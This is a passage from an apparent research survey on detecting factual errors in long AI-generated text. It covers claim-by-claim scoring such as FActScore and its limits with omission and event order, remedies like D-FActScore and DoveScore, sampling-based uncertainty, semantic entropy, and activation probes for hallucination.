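Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England, which says that Mary lost her place in the line of succession and her half-brother Edward became king. It also says she was queen from 1553, but doesn't explain how she returned to the succession. Every statement in such a text can be supported even though the text leaves out the most important part of the story. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit writing that deceives by implication.

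*AuditFraudBench* (2026) collects passages from company reports that investors could read as true statement by statement but that left a false impression. A company might attribute growing revenue to customer demand without mentioning that it had recorded sales too early or pushed excess stock onto its distributors. Annotators judged the passages using evidence from enforcement cases. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) similarly compares news previews with full articles to find omissions that change how readers understand a story.

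A score can penalise omissions if somebody lists beforehand what an answer should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) checks answers against such a list. If an answer meets M items, partly meets P, misses S and contradicts C, its score for one group of items is

s = (M + 0.5 × P − 2 × C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2 × C)

An answer that meets eight items and misses two scores 0.80, but if it contradicts those two instead, it scores 0.33. If everything in the incomplete answer were true, its supported share would be 100%. But writing the list takes expertise, and a reader with an unfamiliar report doesn't have such a list.

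True facts can also mislead when a text combines facts about different people as if they were about one person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) used 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. Models were given passages about these people and asked to write a biography. Llama 2 13B wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belonged to a swimmer and the death date to a man from American football. Wikipedia supported every statement, so the biography's FActScore was 100%, even though the person it described never existed.

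Their alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group and checks the whole group against that page alone. The table gives human scores for 100 biographies per model.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
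| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reverses the order of the two smaller models. Llama copied more from the passages, so its individual statements were more accurate, but it mixed up people more often. An automatic version of D-FActScore gave the same ranking but a gap of only 9 points for Llama, compared with 16 in the human scores.

D-FActScore works because its statements should all be about the same person, a relation simple enough for a program to check. Chiang and Lee point out that other relations can be false too. For example, Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and about 14 million people live in Tokyo, but neither fact is the reason for the other. They left such false causes to future work.

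### MontageLie: true events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark for false causes implied by reordering events. It is named after the film technique of rearranging scenes to create new meaning. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing with John first, the same events suggest that Amy provoked the violence.

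The benchmark has 1,303 items, 666 based on television transcripts and 637 on books. Each item pairs a source, about 4,200 words long on average, with a correct summary and four false versions. GPT-4o mini made the false versions in three steps:

1. It split the correct summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list by a set amount.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote a new text one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the previous ones.

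Events had to be added one at a time because the model often restored the original order when given the whole list. The model was also instructed to avoid unnecessary linking phrases, so the false versions imply a cause mainly through the order of events.

To measure the shuffling, Zheng and colleagues counted inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. A list of n events has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so

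shuffle degree = inversions ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

The degree is 0 for the correct order and 1 for a complete reversal. A small shuffle is harder to detect because most of the story is still in order. "Easy" versions have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, "medium" 0.55 to 0.65, "hard" 0.30 to 0.40 and "extreme" 0.05 to 0.15. In a sample of 50 items, human checkers found that at least 96% of the false versions at each level changed the meaning of the summary, and at least 98% kept its events intact.

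A checker has to give the correct summary a better score than the false versions. The results below are AUCs in per cent, so guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1, which counts shared words | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
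| Llama 3.3 70B, judging the whole text | 61.14 | 60.87 | 58.41 | 54.44 | 58.71 |
| Qwen3 32B, judging the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected from its formula. It adds up scores for individual claims, and the order of the claims doesn't affect the sum, so even a perfect fact checker would give the true story and the false one the same score.

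The slightly better results of ROUGE-1 and AlignScore probably have little to do with order. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and neither method's score changes much from easy to extreme. The correct summaries come from existing collections, while GPT-4o mini wrote the false versions, so small differences in wording may be enough to tell them apart. Some of the advantage of the whole-text judges could have the same cause, but their scores fall as the shuffling becomes subtler, which suggests that they also respond to order.

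A story can be told out of order without being wrong, since a flashback can preserve the true sequence. Zheng and colleagues therefore also rewrote every summary in a different narrative style without changing its meaning. The checkers' scores hardly changed. This suggests that an unusual structure alone doesn't mislead whole-text judges. It isn't evidence of whether FActScore can follow a story, because its score would stay the same whether or not it could.

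All the judges were small or mid-sized models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. There seem to be no published MontageLie results for stronger models. A current frontier model would probably do much better when judging the whole text, since it only has to compare two accounts of the same events. A stronger model would not fix this problem in FActScore, because the formula would still ignore the order of events.

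Stronger models have not clearly improved claim-by-claim checking on ordinary errors either. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three datasets, VeriScore's balanced accuracy averaged 64.5% with GPT-4o mini and 63.7% with GPT-5.1 (guessing gets 50%). It also gave a verdict on fewer sentences with GPT-5.1, 55.9% compared with 73.5%. The choice of claims and evidence may matter as much as the quality of the judge.

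### Putting order into the score

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, separates event facts from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks both kinds against the source. A model then lists the correct events in the order the source implies and in the order the text implies. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. If α is the share of all facts that are events, the full score is

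DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Consider a text with five true events from the cholera outbreak:

1. An infant living beside the Broad Street pump falls ill.
2. Fatal attacks reach 143 in a day.
3. Fatal attacks fall sharply.
4. The pump loses its handle.
5. Whitehead writes about the outbreak in 1867.

A text that swaps the third and fourth events implies that removing the handle caused the fall. Only one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, so the shuffle degree is 1/10. The supported share is still 100%, but DoveScore gives 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

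The same ordering error lowers the score less as the text grows. With five correct descriptive facts added, α is one half and the score becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If the judge wrongly rejects one of those descriptions in a text with the correct order, that text scores 0.90, lower than the text with the false cause. Adding events shrinks the penalty even faster. One adjacent swap among 20 events affects 1 of 190 pairs and lowers the order score to only 0.995, although the swap may reverse the point of the whole story.

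On MontageLie, DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.25%, nearly 15 points above FActScore with the same model and almost 9 above AlignScore. DoveScore was only one point above GPT-4o mini judging the whole text. On the extreme level, where the false versions are most like honest mistakes, it scored 57.87%, slightly below both GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 32B. Its main advantage over a whole-text judge is that it can show which events are out of order.

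Correct order also doesn't show that one event caused another. The "therefore" in the Broad Street paragraph is false even though the dates beside it are correct. If the sorting model used those dates, it would put the events in the right order and DoveScore would deduct nothing. The sentence about Mount Fuji and Tokyo has no events to sort. And DoveScore needs a source that covers the whole story, which a reader of an original argument may not have.

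### Considering all the evidence together

FActScore judges each statement separately, using only the passages that a search returned for it. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead connects statements and passages in one probability model. Each statement starts with a 50% chance of being true and each passage with a 99% chance. A language model estimates how strongly a passage supports or contradicts a statement, and the program combines these estimates.

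In their example, one passage supports a statement with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are certain to be reliable, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the statement is true is then 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.31. Allowing for a small chance that a passage is wrong gives 0.32. A third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, which changes the verdict even though the third passage doesn't mention the statement.

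Marinescu and colleagues compared the methods on 157 biographies with human labels, using Llama 3.1 70B throughout.

| Method | F1 | Average error in the supported share |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.64 | 27 points |
| FActScore | 0.73 | 16 points |
| FactReasoner, each statement with its own passages | 0.71 | 23 points |
| FactReasoner, each statement with all passages | 0.83 | 11 points |
| FactReasoner, also comparing passages with one another | 0.83 | 11 points |

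The gain came from comparing each statement with all the passages, since a passage found for one statement can confirm or refute another. Comparing passages with one another added nothing, mostly because the passages agreed. Four other collections had no human labels to show whether FactReasoner was more accurate, and its scores on them were similar to its competitors'.

The comparisons take a lot of computation. With 31 statements and three passages for each, the program may have to compare every statement with as many as 93 passages, or 2,883 pairs in total, whereas FActScore needs 31 judgements.

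FactReasoner doesn't link the text's own statements to each other, so it can't use one sentence of the paragraph to refute another, though it can weigh conflicting reports of when the pump handle came off. Its structure would in principle allow such links, and adding them would be a more direct way to address the weakness MontageLie exposed than improving the evidence.

### Keeping the qualifiers

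TriQua tries to keep context without giving up small units. It writes a simple fact as a triple, such as (France, is located in, Europe). For a more complex fact, it adds qualifiers. The triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) gets one qualifier for the year 2026 and another for the exclusion of the overseas departments. The whole fact goes to the search and the judge, but the triple and each qualifier count separately in the score:

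TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units, counting repeated units once

If only the year is wrong, TriQua marks the year and gives the fact two points out of three. VeriScore would give it zero, and an editor would have to find the error. But partial credit can be too generous. If a summary applies a result from mice to people, the wrong qualifier makes the whole sentence misleading, yet most of its units may still have support. For such errors, the marked qualifier is more useful than the score.

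The measured gains are small. On the 157 biographies, with the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, and 9.0 for VeriScore. Biographies contain fairly few complicated claims, so they may not show the full benefit of qualifiers.

The difference was clearer on LongFact, a set of answers about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. A model judge found that 98.5% of TriQua's extracted facts preserved the meaning of the text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. A second judge gave the same ranking. However, TriQua's qualifiers can describe only the triple they belong to, so they can't express a condition on another condition, which is common in legal and scientific writing.

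Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested short claims for which the evidence was already available. Judging each claim without splitting it gave the best overall results.

| Method | F1 with Qwen3.5 397B | F1 with Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Splitting hurts partly because one rejected part is enough to reject the claim. If a judge accepts each true part 95% of the time, a true claim with three parts passes 86% of the time. Splitting may still help when a search has to find the evidence, because a narrow question can lead to a better passage. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable.

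ElementCheck uses this idea to decide when to split a sentence. It draws a graph of the relations between the things the sentence mentions. If the graph is compact and connected, a model judges the whole sentence. Otherwise, the model checks the relations separately, with the full sentence still available. On GPT-4o mini, this took about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE. When Wang and colleagues compared verdicts on the same sentences, ElementCheck was no better than VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported claims. It did better when the verdict also had to distinguish contradictions from missing evidence, with a balanced accuracy of 57% compared with 52%. That distinction matters for invented terms because the evidence usually doesn't mention them, rather than contradicting them.

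### Treating the link as a claim

A more direct fix is to tell the splitter to extract relations as well as facts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list causes, time sequences, comparisons and other relations in a sentence before splitting it. *LOOMSUM* (2026) lets a claim cover several sentences when a phrase such as "as a result" connects them. Its instructions also require the splitter to preserve the strength of a causal statement, so that "may have contributed to" doesn't become "caused".

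From the Broad Street paragraph, such a splitter could produce the claim that removing the handle on 8 September ended an outbreak in which fatal attacks had already fallen from 143 to 12 by that day. A judge could reject that claim from the dates alone, without relying on articles that repeat the mistake.

This works only if the text states the relation explicitly. The splitter can extract a relation marked by "therefore" or "as a result", but many of MontageLie's false versions place one event after another and leave the reader to infer the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in ElementCheck, which keeps whole sentences but only partly handles causal reasoning across a longer text. To catch an implied cause, a checker would have to work out what a reader is likely to conclude, then check that conclusion as if the text had stated it.

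## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty and activations

Claim-by-claim checking needs evidence that supports or refutes each claim, and a search often finds none. Other methods need no search because they examine the model that wrote the text. Some measure its uncertainty from its token probabilities or from how much its answers vary. Others read its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

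### Uncertainty about the next word

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(w) × ln p(w)

The sum runs over every token w. The entropy is 0.17 if one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, and 1.39 if all four have 25%. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" gets most of the probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model will probably pick a wrong one.

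This measure takes very little computation, but it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" even when it isn't uncertain about the city. Chakrabarti also found that uncertainty fades almost as soon as a false claim begins, so a model can look certain in the middle of one. Averaging over the whole sentence therefore dilutes the signal. In their main test, Manakul and colleagues detected wrong sentences better from the least likely token than from the average.

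### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT works even when a company hides its model's token probabilities. It rests on the idea that a model will repeat facts it has learned but vary the ones it makes up. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. For each passage, they drew 20 more from the same prompt and asked a language model whether each new passage supported each original sentence. With x = 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for an unclear reply, a sentence's score over N samples is

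S = (1 ÷ N) × Σ xₙ

A sentence that 18 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.9 and is probably false.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score the share of sentences that are faulty, so the baseline for the first column is 73. The second column covers only wholly false sentences and excludes passages that were false throughout.

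| Method | Any inaccurate sentence | Wholly false sentence in a mixed passage |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using a small contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| The same question, asked about a real Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 65.3 |

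Using 20 samples works about as well as using a Wikipedia paragraph in the first column, but the paragraph is 12 points better in the second. The second column is the better guide to long texts from current models, because they resemble the mixed passages far more than GPT-3's mostly inaccurate ones.

Checking an eight-sentence passage against 20 samples takes 160 judgements, although four samples gave nearly the same ranking of passages. The method also scores whole sentences, so it can't identify which part of a sentence is wrong, as *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) notes. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) instead compares individual facts across the samples.

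The simplest version of SelfCheckGPT finds the word in each sentence that occurs least often in other responses sampled from the model for the same prompt. This might catch an invented term such as "source-arrest interval" if the model coined it in one response and didn't use it in the others. But if a user asks what the term means, every sample will contain it, so it won't stand out as rare.

### Semantic entropy

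Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of words. They asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, depending only on chance. Their method samples ten answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a language model decides. Then

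SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model defines a term ten times:

| The ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five meanings, two answers each | −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5 | 1.61 |
| Nine answers with the same false meaning, one with another | −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
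| Ten answers with the same false meaning | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |

The first result is a clear warning, but in the other two cases the false definition looks safe. A correct answer can easily score worse than this one. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, their program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups. If ten answers were split evenly between those two, the entropy would be ln 2, or 0.69, about twice that of the false definition on which nine answers agree.

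Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. These tests included every kind of wrong answer, but Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. They say it is not meant to detect errors learned from bad data or systematic failures of reasoning.

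### Semantic entropy in a long text

Rewriting each sentence of a biography several times doesn't work, because one version may describe the person's family and another their profession. The variation then comes from the choice of topic and reveals nothing about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by turning statements into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into factual claims.
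2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the six results to score the claim.

The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The procedure worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the procedure's errors came from its questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim.

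Asking a model the same question several times could be much more likely to expose an invented term if the question asks for the term rather than its definition. A model may define "source-arrest interval" the same way every time. It seems much less likely to produce that exact name again when asked what epidemiologists call the time from closing a source to the end of an outbreak. But the prompt for each new answer includes the text so far, so the model can copy the term once it has appeared. Farquhar and colleagues did not test invented terms in this way.

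The procedure can do little to detect a false inference, even if the splitter turns it into a claim. For example, a model that has learned the popular account of the Broad Street pump may give the same wrong explanation every time it is asked.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Checking a page with 100 claims takes 600 questions and 1,800 answers, and the program must then compare the answers' meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by estimating the entropy statistically. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces it further by predicting semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer, but is somewhat less accurate.

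### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied, each time against the same number of correct answers. The figures below are average AUCs over four models and two sets of short questions.

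| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The drop for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition, because an answer that never changes has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower. The other drops are more informative because they suggest that a repeated error also looks more like a correct answer in the model's probabilities and activations.

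Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated across samples, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors in better models.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations and combined its score with that of the first model's own probe. Part of the benefit probably comes from using a model that knows more. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's probe no weight. But even models with 3 billion parameters improved the results a little.

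Checking with a second model is less useful when both models have learned the same misconception, as they may have with the pump handle. A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its argument is valid. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that a model can continue a text with low entropy and still give an invalid explanation.

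### A probe for fabricated entities

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long answers, which required a label for every token. They collected prompts that call for many details, including questions about court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer, searched the web and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two counted as hallucinated. They discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word, in case Claude had made it up. They trained the probes on about 25,000 answers from five models.

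For each token i, the probe takes the activations hᵢ from a layer near the end of the model and calculates

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The calculation adds almost no computation to generation, so a program can flag an entity while the model is still writing.

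A simple training rule would demand a high score for every token in a false entity. In "born in 2002", however, only the last digits may be wrong. The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ × BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

Here y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for supported, and wᵢ gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. Suppose the four tokens of a false entity score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first part of the formula gives a penalty of 6.3, because three scores are low. The second part gives only 0.1, because it uses only the highest score. If the entity were true, the second part would give a penalty of 2.3. The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates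 on the highest-scoring one.

A stronger version also trains small adjustments to the model's layers (LoRA), which can change what the model writes. When training included no penalty for such changes, a judge preferred the adjusted Llama-3.1-8B to the original in only 36% of comparisons. Adding a penalty raised this to 53% and barely affected detection.

The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
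|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA: short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH: worked solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

None of the training answers came from HealthBench, so the probes were not merely recognising familiar topics. The comparison with semantic entropy is less fair than it looks, because Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations instead of using the question method from the biographies. Those continuations can differ simply because the sentence could continue in another way. Token entropy, which takes far less compute, did as well as this version of semantic entropy on LongFact and better on HealthBench. The score of 0.71 is therefore weak evidence of how the question method would perform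 on these answers.

### How many alarms are false

The LoRA probe caught about 72% of the fabricated entities in LongFact at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 100 entities, five of them fabricated, it would catch about 3.6 of the five and wrongly flag 9.5 others, so just over a quarter of its flags would be right.

The labels are another source of error. The labelling model missed about one in five of the errors that the researchers planted to test it. The evaluation therefore counts a false alarm when a probe correctly flags an entity that the labelling model overlooked, and a success when the probe has learned to ignore the kinds of error that the labelling model misses.

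Obeso and colleagues also used probe scores to stop a model in the middle of an answer and make it say "I don't know". On SimpleQA, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%, but reduced the share it attempted from 76% to 19%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. The researchers consider this loss too great for practical use.

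### Why short answers are a poor guide

Most earlier research on these detectors also used short questions. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers improved with more training examples, but their AUC on long answers stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind those trained on short ones. Short answers therefore don't replace long ones as training data, even though long answers are expensive to label.

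Asking a model to check its own sentences is also less reliable in long answers. When Llama models judged whether a sentence they had just written contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers and 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Training them for this task barely helped.

The short test was also unusually easy because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five. In a long text, a detector has to judge details that the model might get right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

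### Relations between real things

Many false statements connect real entities in the wrong way, which Obeso and colleagues name as the main limit of their method. In one span from their data, both names are real, but the text wrongly claims that the US Senate never ratified something because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes had some relational errors to learn from. However, half of the spans were no longer than five tokens, so most of the training concerned small details. The method also doesn't target reasoning errors or contradictions of a supplied source.

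The mathematics results are the best evidence that the probes learned something broader. The probes were never trained on mathematics, yet they told right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.88. Each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it. Solutions to hard problems may be longer and so have more chances of a high score, which could explain part of the result. The test checked only whether the final answer was right, not whether the highest-scoring token was near the mistake.

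### From entities to claims and sources

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire extended the approach from entities to claims. One probe uses Gemma 3 12B's activations to mark where each checkable claim begins and ends. A second uses the activations across the whole claim to estimate the probability that it is false.

The second probe reached an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the claims. In realistic use, it relied on the first probe's marks and read activations from a version of Gemma that had since been trained further. About 85% of its flags were then correct, but it found only 56% of the false claims. The main results don't show how many of the 44% it missed were false relations between real things.

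Prasad and colleagues also used probes as a reward in training. When the detector flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and further probes scored the retraction or correction. The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Leaving the corrections in the text while Gemma continued writing accounted for 35 percentage points of this reduction, and seems to have made the model more careful afterwards. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 over most of the training, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Gemini provided the labels for both training and evaluation, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both.

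*Grounding Probes* (2026) addresses contradictions of a supplied source, the closest any of these methods comes to misleading paraphrase. Its probes read the activations of a separate observer model, so they don't need access to the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues had similarly found that when a probe on one model read another model's answers, its AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A reader could therefore check a text from a closed commercial model by running it through an open one.

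The inputs in *Grounding Probes* were short, however, at no more than about 2,700 tokens. Its training and test data also follow the same annotation rules, and the paper acknowledges that good scores alone can't show whether a probe tracks support in the source or just those rules. *PARALLAX* (2026) raises a similar concern about the medical benchmark MedHallu. GPT-4 could see the reference answer when it wrote the benchmark's examples, so a detector may learn how closely a text's wording matches that answer instead of whether the text is true.

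Probes don't always beat simpler measures. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes did in all six models above 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157 AUC. None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters. Obeso and colleagues had one similar result, on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy reached 0.94 and the simple probe 0.92. The advantage of probes is clearest in long answers, where a model has many acceptable ways to continue.

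### Probes for reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on worked solutions to mathematics problems to predict, from the activations at the end of a solution, whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. Comparing five attempts gave an AUC of 0.82, and using the model's stated confidence gave 0.67. The probes' AUC on new problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across models.

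The probe's AUC was 0.79 after only the first step of a solution, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors without expressing doubt. A simpler explanation is that the probe largely identifies hard problems, on which the model often fails.

One of their own experiments supports this explanation. They generated 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to choose the best. With Qwen2.5-3B, the probe chose a correct solution 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems, so a detector that could reliably tell sound solutions from flawed ones should have done much better. Wrong solutions did get somewhat higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, so difficulty doesn't fully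 explain the scores. Still, a reader who is warned only that a problem is hard won't know which step to doubt.

Other researchers tried to locate the faulty step. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tracks a model's activations from one step to the next and looks for an unusual jump, using solutions with a correctness label on every step. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that factually wrong steps in medical reasoning have more volatile activations from layer to layer, even among steps of similar complexity. This finding concerns factual errors, so the signal may not reveal an invalid inference from true facts.

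*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for the step after which a model can no longer recover. The training labels come from restarting the model at different points in a solution and recording how often it still reaches the right answer. This works for problems with an answer key, but an essay on the Broad Street outbreak doesn't have one, so a person would have to mark its bad inferences by hand before a probe could be trained to find them.

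## What model judges and human readers miss

Detectors usually learn from labels made by people or by a model judge, a language model asked to decide whether a text contains an error. If judges and readers overlook the same errors, a detector can miss them too and still get a high score.

### How a model judge works

A judge receives the text and a question such as "Does this contain misinformation?", often with a source or a list of error types. It answers yes or no, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. If its token probabilities are available, they give a score:

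suspicion = P("yes" | question, source, text)

The judge generates its verdict by predicting the next token, just as the writer generated the text. Without a source to check against, it has only what it learned in training, so it may lack the same facts the writer lacked.

Judges may also read for the gist and miss that a statement differs from the one they expected, as when models silently corrected citations in VeriCite or filled gaps in proofs.

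Longer texts seem to make errors harder to find. Llama models judged their own sentences less accurately in long answers than in short ones. On MontageLie, judges that read whole stories did only somewhat better than guessing. Those were older models, but GPT-5.5 also found fewer errors in research proofs when it read them whole than when it checked them module by module. None of these tests changed only the length, so it is unclear how much length itself matters.

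### Models checking their own statements

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether older models could recognise false statements they had written. They started with 26,803 sentences about simple facts, such as where a musician was born. A model paraphrased each sentence, then made a false version by changing one phrase. In one case, it described the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey as Irish. The same model then judged each version separately.

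| Model | False sentences caught when answering at once | False sentences caught after reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (smaller sample) | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Reasoning helped because the models wrote down what they knew about each part of the sentence and could then compare it with the claim. It also led the two GPT models, but not Llama, to wrongly flag more true sentences. The published scores imply that this error rate rose from about 4% to 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

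A model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% about people and entertainment. When Kadotani and colleagues sorted the sentences into 20 groups by how often people viewed the related Wikipedia pages, the share caught rose with popularity (correlation 0.57). Models are therefore least useful for checking obscure facts, which readers are also least likely to know.

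Natural errors may be harder for a model to catch than these, because the models made these by changing true sentences on instruction, while a model that hallucinates often lacks the true fact.

### Errors planted in research papers

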